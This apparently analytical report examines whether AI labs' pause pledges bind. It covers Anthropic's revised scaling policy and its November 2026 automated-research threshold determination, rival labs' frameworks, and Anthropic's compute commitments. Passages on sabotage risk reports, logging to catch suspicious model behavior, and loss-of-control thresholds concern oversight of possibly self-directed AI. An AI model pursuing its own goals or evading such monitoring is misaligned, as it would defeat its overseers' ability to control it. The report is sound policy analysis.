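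On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its lower threshold for automated AI research. It also admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like. The company then removed the old system of thresholds just as its models were nearing one of them. Crossing that threshold probably would not have forced a pause, however. The main requirement was a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and the company published most of such a case, a sabotage risk report, on the same day as the announcement. Only the higher threshold, which had much harder security requirements, could have forced a pause.

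### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics who call the change a broken promise argue that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. They say a promise to stop alone matters only when others keep going, so withdrawing it for that reason abandons it entirely. Transformer made the same point by correcting "cannot" to "will not". Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competitors.

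Anthropic defends the changes by saying that it always called the policy a "living document", followed the published procedure for changing it and explained why. It also took on new duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. In these reports it must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky, which is a more awkward disclosure than any the first version required. Anthropic also sets public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress.

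GovAI supports the critics in one respect. The commitment to pause was in the first version of the policy and, by its account, in every version up to 2.2, so Anthropic did withdraw a real commitment. But Anthropic appears to have cancelled it before it required a pause, since no public evidence shows that the company reached a threshold without the safeguards and carried on while the commitment was in force.

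Anthropic did not breach its 2023 pledge, but that should give little comfort to someone judging the next one, because the board could change the pledge before its conditions were met. The same is true of the current pledge. The law adds little assurance. GovAI note that policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became a foundation for California's SB 53 and other AI laws, but Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

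The public record doesn't show that debt caused the change, although a lab whose real reason was money would choose the collective action argument because it sounds better. Anthropic's deletion of its promise to have money ready for a pause is stronger evidence of a financial motive, since a company worried only about rivals could have kept that promise.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's remaining firm promises to delay are in Appendix A, a one-page table of commitments related to competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

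1. Has Anthropic built a highly capable model, or is it about to? If not, the appendix does not require a delay.
2. Is there clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too? If so, Anthropic is in the lead. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
3. If competitors are close, is there strong evidence that every one of them can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained? If so, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their safety as best it can tell.
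4. If neither condition is met, Anthropic has made no promise to delay.

Under another clause, if a rival adopts a single better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The promise is strongest when Anthropic is far ahead, and when everyone is being careful. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause would be most expensive and when many people would most want one.

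A lab could honestly conclude that the conditions are not met. The condition about its lead requires clear evidence that no rival will soon have an equivalent model, which would be hard to get because labs keep their unreleased models secret. The policy also doesn't define "soon". If Anthropic's staff think they are probably four months ahead but can't be sure, they have no duty to delay. If they are sure, the delay itself uses up the lead, and the commitment ends when the lead stops being significant, which would happen before it reached zero. A four-month lead could therefore support a delay of less than four months.

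The condition about safe competitors is even harder to satisfy. Suppose five companies are close to a highly capable model. Four publish detailed safety cases and the fifth publishes nothing. Anthropic then lacks strong evidence about the fifth company, so the commitment does not apply, even though that company might be safe and merely secretive. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often not have enough information to tell and will have to use its best judgment.

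The problem gets worse if several labs adopt the same rule. If two labs with weak safeguards each promise to match the other once the other is demonstrably safe, both can carry on indefinitely without breaking their word. The rule would oblige labs that started with strong safeguards to keep them, but labs with weak ones would have to improve only if one of them moved first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in safety measures that others can verify, which would be such a move, but it has set no deadline.

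Since April 2026 the appendix has also included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification because it had always been free to pause. That's true, and it also means the statement adds no obligation.

The policy does set extra requirements for continuing in one case. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high risk, and defends going ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it has done to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, a decision normally left to executives.

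### November 2026: Anthropic meets its own threshold

The threshold for automated AI research is the one that matters for Appendix A, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared it met.

Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration is likely to follow.

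Doubling the speed of AI progress takes much more than doubling the yearly gain, because gains multiply. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double speed, two such years fit into one, and the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9). To meet Anthropic's standard, progress has to be twice as fast as both the speed the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has ever sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

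Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not researcher productivity. The July revision excluded a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or falling because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. The exclusion is sensible, but it means fewer situations meet the threshold.

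The July revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date for which METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models. The review agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision had to depend on someone's judgment.

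Outsiders can't easily repeat that judgment. METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators could still publish their overall conclusions about risk. METR had unusually good access, but readers of the public text still have to take a lot on trust.

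Zinner compares three versions of the same paragraph in Anthropic's share filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. In the amended prospectus, the company also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) judged from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

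On 10 November the company filed a second amendment. It had now determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had written in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is a good feature of the rule, because evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research has been done, and a lab that waited for it would act late.

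Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because it could have used the doubt about its current models as an excuse to wait. But a company selling shares faces legal risk if it omits important facts, and many investors would see faster research as good news. The public learned from a document written for people buying shares that the most important threshold in the policy had been crossed. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time.

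### What follows from crossing it

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. The company's own plan at this point has five parts:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models
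- systematic assessments of whether Claude's behavior and tendencies are what they should be
- internal attempts to break its safeguards that work better than those of all the outsiders in its paid bug-finding program
- Risk Reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent outside expert

Parts of the plan were in place before November. Anthropic had launched the security research by April 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic finished the work on breaking its own safeguards on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bug-finding program for biological weapons safeguards. The roadmap goals seem to have led to completed work. But Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", and if it misses one, it explains this in its next report, with no effect on training.

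The recommendations to the industry are far stricter. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organization RAND. The developer should also show that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't do so, and that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Under the policy in force until February, Anthropic tied its most demanding security requirements to a similar threshold and promised not to train or deploy models without meeting them. If it had kept that policy, it would now have to show that its security was ready for the models it expects, or hold them back.

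Under the current policy, only Appendix A can require Anthropic to delay. It is already unclear whether the first step is satisfied, because "highly capable" describes a model, while the November determination was about the company's overall rate of progress and models it has not identified. If those models are imminent, the remaining steps depend on competitors. OpenAI and Google are also building frontier models, so it seems unlikely that there will be clear evidence of an unchallenged lead or strong evidence that every close competitor has contained its risks. Anthropic could therefore continue without breaking any of its commitments. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

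On 19 November the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The threshold triggers the steps listed above, although the phrase suggests a slowdown. The article also reported criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, who accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself.

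At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) published his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it down and proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition is much harder to meet than any the company has written into its policy, under which a missing safeguard was once enough reason to stop. It also depends on whether Anthropic believes AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view on this more than he argues for it.

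Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's essay revealed a delay in training. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. He hopes to formalize them over time, but until then Anthropic can end them whenever it chooses.

The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, six months after the last. If it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important evidence, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish comments on it. Anthropic must also state in the report whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry at this threshold and, if not, why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risk.

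## Reading the pledge: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others

Anthropic's current policy allows it to continue developing models even when a safeguard is missing. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, still publish conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Google DeepMind mostly promises to withhold a release. The value of these promises depends on their exact wording and on which version is in force.

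OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, so anyone relying on its clauses should check for a third version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) from February, and xAI's current framework (2026) from 30 June.

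OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and the more serious Critical. Meta and Microsoft use the same two words for levels of risk.

| Company | Promise about stopping | What triggers it | Training or release | If a rival moves first | Who can amend the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level | A Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Training at Critical, release at High | It may lower its safeguards, on stated conditions | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
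| Google DeepMind | To release a model only when an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable | A model that reaches one of its capability levels | Release and risky internal uses; training only through security | Rivals' models count when it judges the risk | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
| Meta | To continue development only if the risk is within "acceptable levels" | A Critical risk rating | Both | No specific clause | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
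| Microsoft | To "pause development and deployment" | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Both | No specific clause, but it weighs what a model adds to existing tools | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes |
| xAI | To proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | Its own finding that the risk is unacceptable | Both | No specific clause | Not stated |

None of the five companies promises to keep a pause affordable, as Anthropic did in 2023.

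### Holding back a release and stopping training

OpenAI restricts the release of models at its High level, but says it will halt development only at the higher level, Critical. A model is High in biology if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI will not release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but it can keep training the model as long as the weights are secure. A model is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help.

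The halt could also be short, because it lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and specifying a safeguard takes less time than building one. OpenAI says elsewhere that a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, so writing a standard would not be enough to resume. But OpenAI has published detailed examples only for the High level, so outsiders have nothing to compare a Critical standard against.

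OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risks are too high, but the document has no equivalent of the halt. An assessor who read only this document would miss OpenAI's strongest commitment.

Google DeepMind promises less. It requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for risky uses inside Google, but still not for further development. Its security requirement does cover further development, which counts as acceptable for a model past a threshold only if the model's weights are well enough protected. Google DeepMind can decide that they are, for example because its protection matches what other companies give to similar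 models. It does not say what would happen to a training run if the protection fell short.

Microsoft has the plainest pledge. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. The framework covers models that Microsoft builds or substantially retrains, so a pause would not stop the company from selling computing power to Anthropic.

No company on the list clearly promises to withdraw a model already on sale. Microsoft's pause in "deployment" could include withdrawal. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if running it would unjustifiably increase a risk. A pause under these pledges would therefore usually leave existing revenue in place.

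### Recommendations that look like promises

Google DeepMind recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each of its main thresholds. For a model that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost, it recommends level 4, but stresses that the whole field must adopt that level and considers the recommendations "of limited social utility" if other developers ignore them. Google could train such a model at level 3 without breaking a promise, provided it judged that level adequate. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry have the same weakness.

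OpenAI's pledge is less clear because the words "halt further development" appear in a column headed "safeguard guidelines", which sounds like advice. It is fairer to read the halt as a commitment, since OpenAI also writes that Critical models require safeguards during development. But OpenAI could still cite the heading if it wanted to avoid halting.

Meta says it will protect the weights of models at its Critical level, the most dangerous, from theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its description of the less dangerous High level has no such phrase, which may be an accident of drafting. The qualification at the Critical level is the only place in the five frameworks where commercial cost openly limits what a company will do at its highest level of danger.

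### Thresholds without a test

A threshold can trigger a pause only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. xAI's framework is the weakest on this point. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but lists no tiers. The sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month earlier, which does list the tiers. xAI may have copied the sentence without the tiers, or both companies may have drawn on an older text. xAI (2025) said that its previous framework outlined "quantitative thresholds". The June 2026 framework gives no numbers, so xAI can decide for itself which risks are acceptable.

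Microsoft describes its thresholds for weapons, hacking and autonomy in words, which leaves some room for judgment but gives evaluators something to test. It has no threshold yet for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, and is still researching how to test for it. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has nevertheless said publicly that the company would halt a system that might go rogue, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. Microsoft has not written down what level of that risk would trigger a halt.

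Meta publishes the most numbers. In its simpler hacking tests, a model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If it solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. For biology, Meta gives an illustrative standard for releasing a model that has crossed the High threshold. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when someone tries to trick it. Outsiders could check figures like these, although the 40% standard is lenient, since a model could answer unsafely in more than half of those cases and still pass.

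These scores help Meta decide whether a model is High risk and, if so, whether it is still safe enough to release. Meta gives no score that separates High from Critical, the level at which it might have to stop development.

OpenAI says a model reaches Critical self-improvement if it delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. At that speed, about three more generations would arrive during three months of waiting for confirmation. OpenAI calls this speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which it specifies no test.

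OpenAI's fivefold speedup is much further off than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although the two companies measure from different baselines. The point at which OpenAI promises to halt may therefore come very late.

### Nearly Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

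OpenAI introduced stricter security and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, rather than halting all work on Astra. Whether this followed the framework depends on how one treats "cannot rule out". OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has, out of caution, treated models as past a threshold when it could not show otherwise. By that practice, Astra should have triggered the halt, at least until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. The new controls may have been that standard, but OpenAI did not describe them that way in the announcement.

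Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. The Preparedness Framework has no separate rule for a model that is probably, but not certainly, Critical.

### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of ability. It must meet these conditions:

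- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

The clause is in version 2. It does not mention the halt, but a lower standard for Critical safeguards would take less time to meet, which would shorten any halt.

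Suppose OpenAI requires its safeguards to block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, which is easier once the rival's model is available, because serious attackers would probably use the model with weaker safeguards. The most useful condition may be the duty to acknowledge the change, since outsiders would then know that the standard had dropped.

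OpenAI can also take rivals into account without an announcement. When its internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect their models. This happens in the ordinary review, so the conditions listed above do not apply. An assessor who watches only for public use of the rival clause could miss a gradual loosening of safeguards.

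Google DeepMind takes only this quieter approach. It reasons that if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". It does not promise to announce when this reasoning has affected a decision, or to stay safer than the weakest rival. Microsoft similarly considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download.

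This reasoning applies less to Meta's thresholds, because Meta measures several dangers against what people could do without advanced AI. By that measure, a rival's careless release would not make Meta's model less dangerous. Meta may still revise its safeguards as "industry practices evolve".

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different promise about rivals in its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding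 within two years.

The Charter promise and the rival clause can coexist, because one concerns a careful rival that is ahead and the other a careless one. But a rival's success would be a reason for OpenAI to stop under the Charter, while a rival's release is a reason to relax its requirements under the newer clause.

Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks repeats the Charter promise or assigns anyone to decide whether another project qualifies, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound. Keeping the promise would also be extremely expensive now. Unlike in a temporary pause, OpenAI would stop competing for good while still owing for the computers it had reserved, unless the other project took them over. Until OpenAI states how it would now apply the promise, an assessor should give it little weight.

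### Changing the text before it applies

All five companies can rewrite their frameworks without anyone else's consent. Microsoft publishes important revisions within 30 days of adopting them, so a weaker rule could be in force for a month before the public learned of it.

Meta's change log records the clearest retreat. On 7 April 2026, the company changed its measure for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and its measure for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The next day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as "more rigorous".

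Meta's description has some merit. A model now counts as High if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the main test used to be whether it would uniquely enable one. More models should therefore reach the threshold. Meta also added loss of control to its list of risks, named the officials responsible and promised detailed public reports.

Meta has also kept its condition on development. It says it will continue work on a Critical model only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. On paper this is stricter than OpenAI's halt, which can end once OpenAI has specified its safeguards. Changing the label from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" still matters, because it affects what people expect to happen while they debate whether the safeguards work, and makes it easier for a manager to argue for continuing.

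OpenAI's promise to halt training was provisional from the start. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical. When it announced its compliance document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August a model had come close to Critical and OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework. Updating the rules at that point was reasonable, since OpenAI had never published a full Critical standard, but the company was also reconsidering its only promise to halt training just when it might have had to give something up to keep it.

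### What outside assessments measure

No outside assessment shows whether a company would keep its pause pledge, and using the results to judge that can mislead. METR compared twelve published policies but did not score how firmly each company has committed itself. The comparison is also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all replaced the versions METR used.

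The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the measures in the EU's code of practice for AI. It lists a framework for five of the eight companies it covers. The other three are DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai), although Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and technical research. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral last.

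These grades describe a company's safety work as a whole. Anthropic came first a few months after it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, and Meta moved up after it removed the word "Stop". Both may have deserved their places for other reasons, such as openness or better testing. A high rank is some evidence that a company takes safety seriously, but it does not show that the company's pause pledge is binding.

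Two close readings by outside analysts address the question more directly, though neither gives a score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges version 2 clearly better than its predecessor, partly because it covers the danger of misaligned models used inside the company. But the essay objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a standard, a lab can accept weak evidence for its safeguards and will rarely have to pause.

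*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also finds an overall improvement, especially in security and in the new lower thresholds for less severe risks. Its main criticisms are that the governance section is thin and that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. It adds that v3.1 was the first version the company published without a press release.

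## Adding up what is owed and what can be cancelled

How long a lab could keep a pause pledge depends partly on the bills due during the pause. Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion on 2 November 2026 and $900.9 billion on 10 November, but many of those payments are years away and some may never fall due. An assessor therefore has to check what the total includes, count only the payments due during the pause, and subtract whatever the lab could cancel in time.

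### Why the reported totals differ

Within about a month, press and newsletter accounts put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, $750 billion and $800 billion.

The $518 billion figure came from a confidential draft of the share filing, which Reuters saw in September. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) lists the six suppliers the figure covered. The table compares the draft's sums with those Anthropic later made public.

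| Supplier | September draft ($ billion) | October or November filing ($ billion) | Does Anthropic owe it regardless of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 121.3 | Yes |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | Yes, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Yes |
| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | Only until it can leave on 90 days' notice |
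| AMD (a chipmaker) | more than 20 | – | Depends on several conditions |

The first four rows of the draft total $413.7 billion, which is why reports said that Anthropic owed about 80% of the $518 billion regardless of how much compute it used.

Anthropic left the total blank in its first public filing, on 26 October, so readers added up the contracts themselves and reached different totals because they counted different things. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

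Some of the increase since September was real. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed* (2026) traces $245 billion to contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June. The November total is higher still, mainly because it includes leases that Anthropic has signed but that had not begun by 30 September. AIStockWire puts the future payments on those leases at $451.2 billion, half of the $900.9 billion.

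The November total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Most of that appears to be for extra capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for this capacity, depending on prices and how much of it arrives. Anthropic could therefore pay more than $1 trillion without signing anything new.

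Suppliers' filings are a useful check on Anthropic's prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two and found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that the prospectus does not name.

### One year's bill

A pause lasts months or perhaps a year or two, so the yearly bill matters much more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, about 8% of the total, according to EconoTimes. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and substantially all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6 billion is a different sum from the $451.2 billion of leases that had not begun. Subtracting these cumulative amounts gives the payments in each period.

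| Period | Payments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

At these averages, about $18 billion of payments would fall due during a three-month pause in early 2027, and about $29 billion during one in 2029. The figure for after 2030 is low, but it will presumably rise as Anthropic signs more contracts before then.

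Payments also rise within each period, which the averages don't show. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts payments on longer-term commitments at $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that have yet to start. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of about $39 billion a year. These costs are therefore set to rise steeply even if Anthropic buys nothing more.

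Payments generally start on delivery, so a late data center would help a paused lab by delaying its payments, though it hurts a lab that is short of computers. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the computing capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

### How much of it is firm

The narrowest count of Anthropic's firm commitments is the $276.2 billion it must spend with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean calculates that Anthropic would pay the three companies about $34 billion a year if it spread each contract's minimum spending evenly over the term. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end the Google and Amazon contracts, like the Microsoft one, only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

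The Broadcom leases are also firm, since neither side can cancel them unless there is a default. Adding them brings the firm total to $437.4 billion, close to the $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts that AIStockWire marks as non-cancelable and to the 70% of $630 billion in Tully's count.

The widest count of firm commitments is $681.6 billion, about three-quarters of the $895.4 billion total. It excludes about $213.8 billion that Anthropic told investors either carries termination rights or depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can secure "financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals". The $681.6 billion includes many leases whose terms are not public, so it is best treated as an upper limit on what is firm.

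AIStockWire lists a further $218 billion of Anthropic's contracts as partly cancellable. This figure is close to the $213.8 billion but covers a different set of agreements. It includes some contracts at their maximum value and excludes data center leases.

### Why the conditional part gives little relief

Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported in September 2026, $213.8 billion, or almost a quarter, is conditional or terminable. Someone could cite this in defense of a pause pledge, but very little of it is due soon. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the following 12 months, and only $4.3 billion of that was conditional or terminable. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that this $4.3 billion is 2% of the $213.8 billion. Anthropic expects to pay the other $209.5 billion after September 2027.

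If Anthropic had to pause in January 2027 and every conditional arrangement ended the same day, its bill for the following 12 months would fall by at most $4.3 billion, from $69.8 billion to $65.5 billion.

From October 2027, the conditional share rises to about a quarter of what remains. If it were spread evenly over the later years, about $30 billion of the average $117 billion a year up to 2030 could be cancelled. Anthropic has not published the actual spread, so this is a rough estimate.

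Anthropic also doesn't control most of the known conditions. If Lambda, a smaller cloud company, doesn't secure a lease on a building, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Nscale, another cloud company, must use its "best efforts" to raise money. AMD's agreement depends partly on financing, prices and capacity terms. These provisions protect Anthropic from paying for computers that nobody builds, but if Lambda gets its lease during a pause, Anthropic will owe the money.

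Some of the $213.8 billion carries termination rights that Anthropic might be able to use by choice, but the company did not report that amount separately. An assessor should therefore treat the conditional part as relief that might happen to be available in a later pause, and give it almost no weight in an early one.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. If he is right, more of the conditional contracts will lapse. Musk is not a neutral observer, because he sells computing power in competition with those companies.

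### The SpaceX notice right

The agreements with SpaceX contain the clearest exit that Anthropic can use on its own. They could cost up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The monthly cost would be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither company can end the two agreements during their initial periods, which run until January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could be out of the first agreement by early April and the second by the end of May.

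If Anthropic began a pause in December 2026, it would still owe SpaceX between about $12 billion and $19 billion before it could leave both agreements, depending on how the monthly fee is divided between them. After that, it would avoid paying about $37 billion a year.

The 12-month bill may already exclude the SpaceX fees that Anthropic could avoid by giving notice. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's longer-term firm payments for the year to September 2027 at about $45.8 billion. Those payments and the $4.3 billion of conditional payments account for all but roughly $20 billion of the $69.8 billion bill. The remainder equals a little over six months of SpaceX fees at the full rate, and Anthropic can leave the two SpaceX agreements about six and eight months into that year. The bill therefore probably counts SpaceX fees only up to the earliest dates Anthropic can leave. If so, giving notice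 would not lower the bill, and staying would add at least $12 billion to it by the end of September 2027.

Anthropic's earliest exit from its SpaceX contract has also become later and more expensive. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that each company disclosed. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August 2026. By October, that date had moved to January 2027, and the monthly fee had risen so far above the original $1.25 billion that the 90 days after notice would cost about $9.3 billion. Anthropic got far more capacity in return, but a lab that keeps extending its contract before it can leave has less flexibility than the notice clause suggests.

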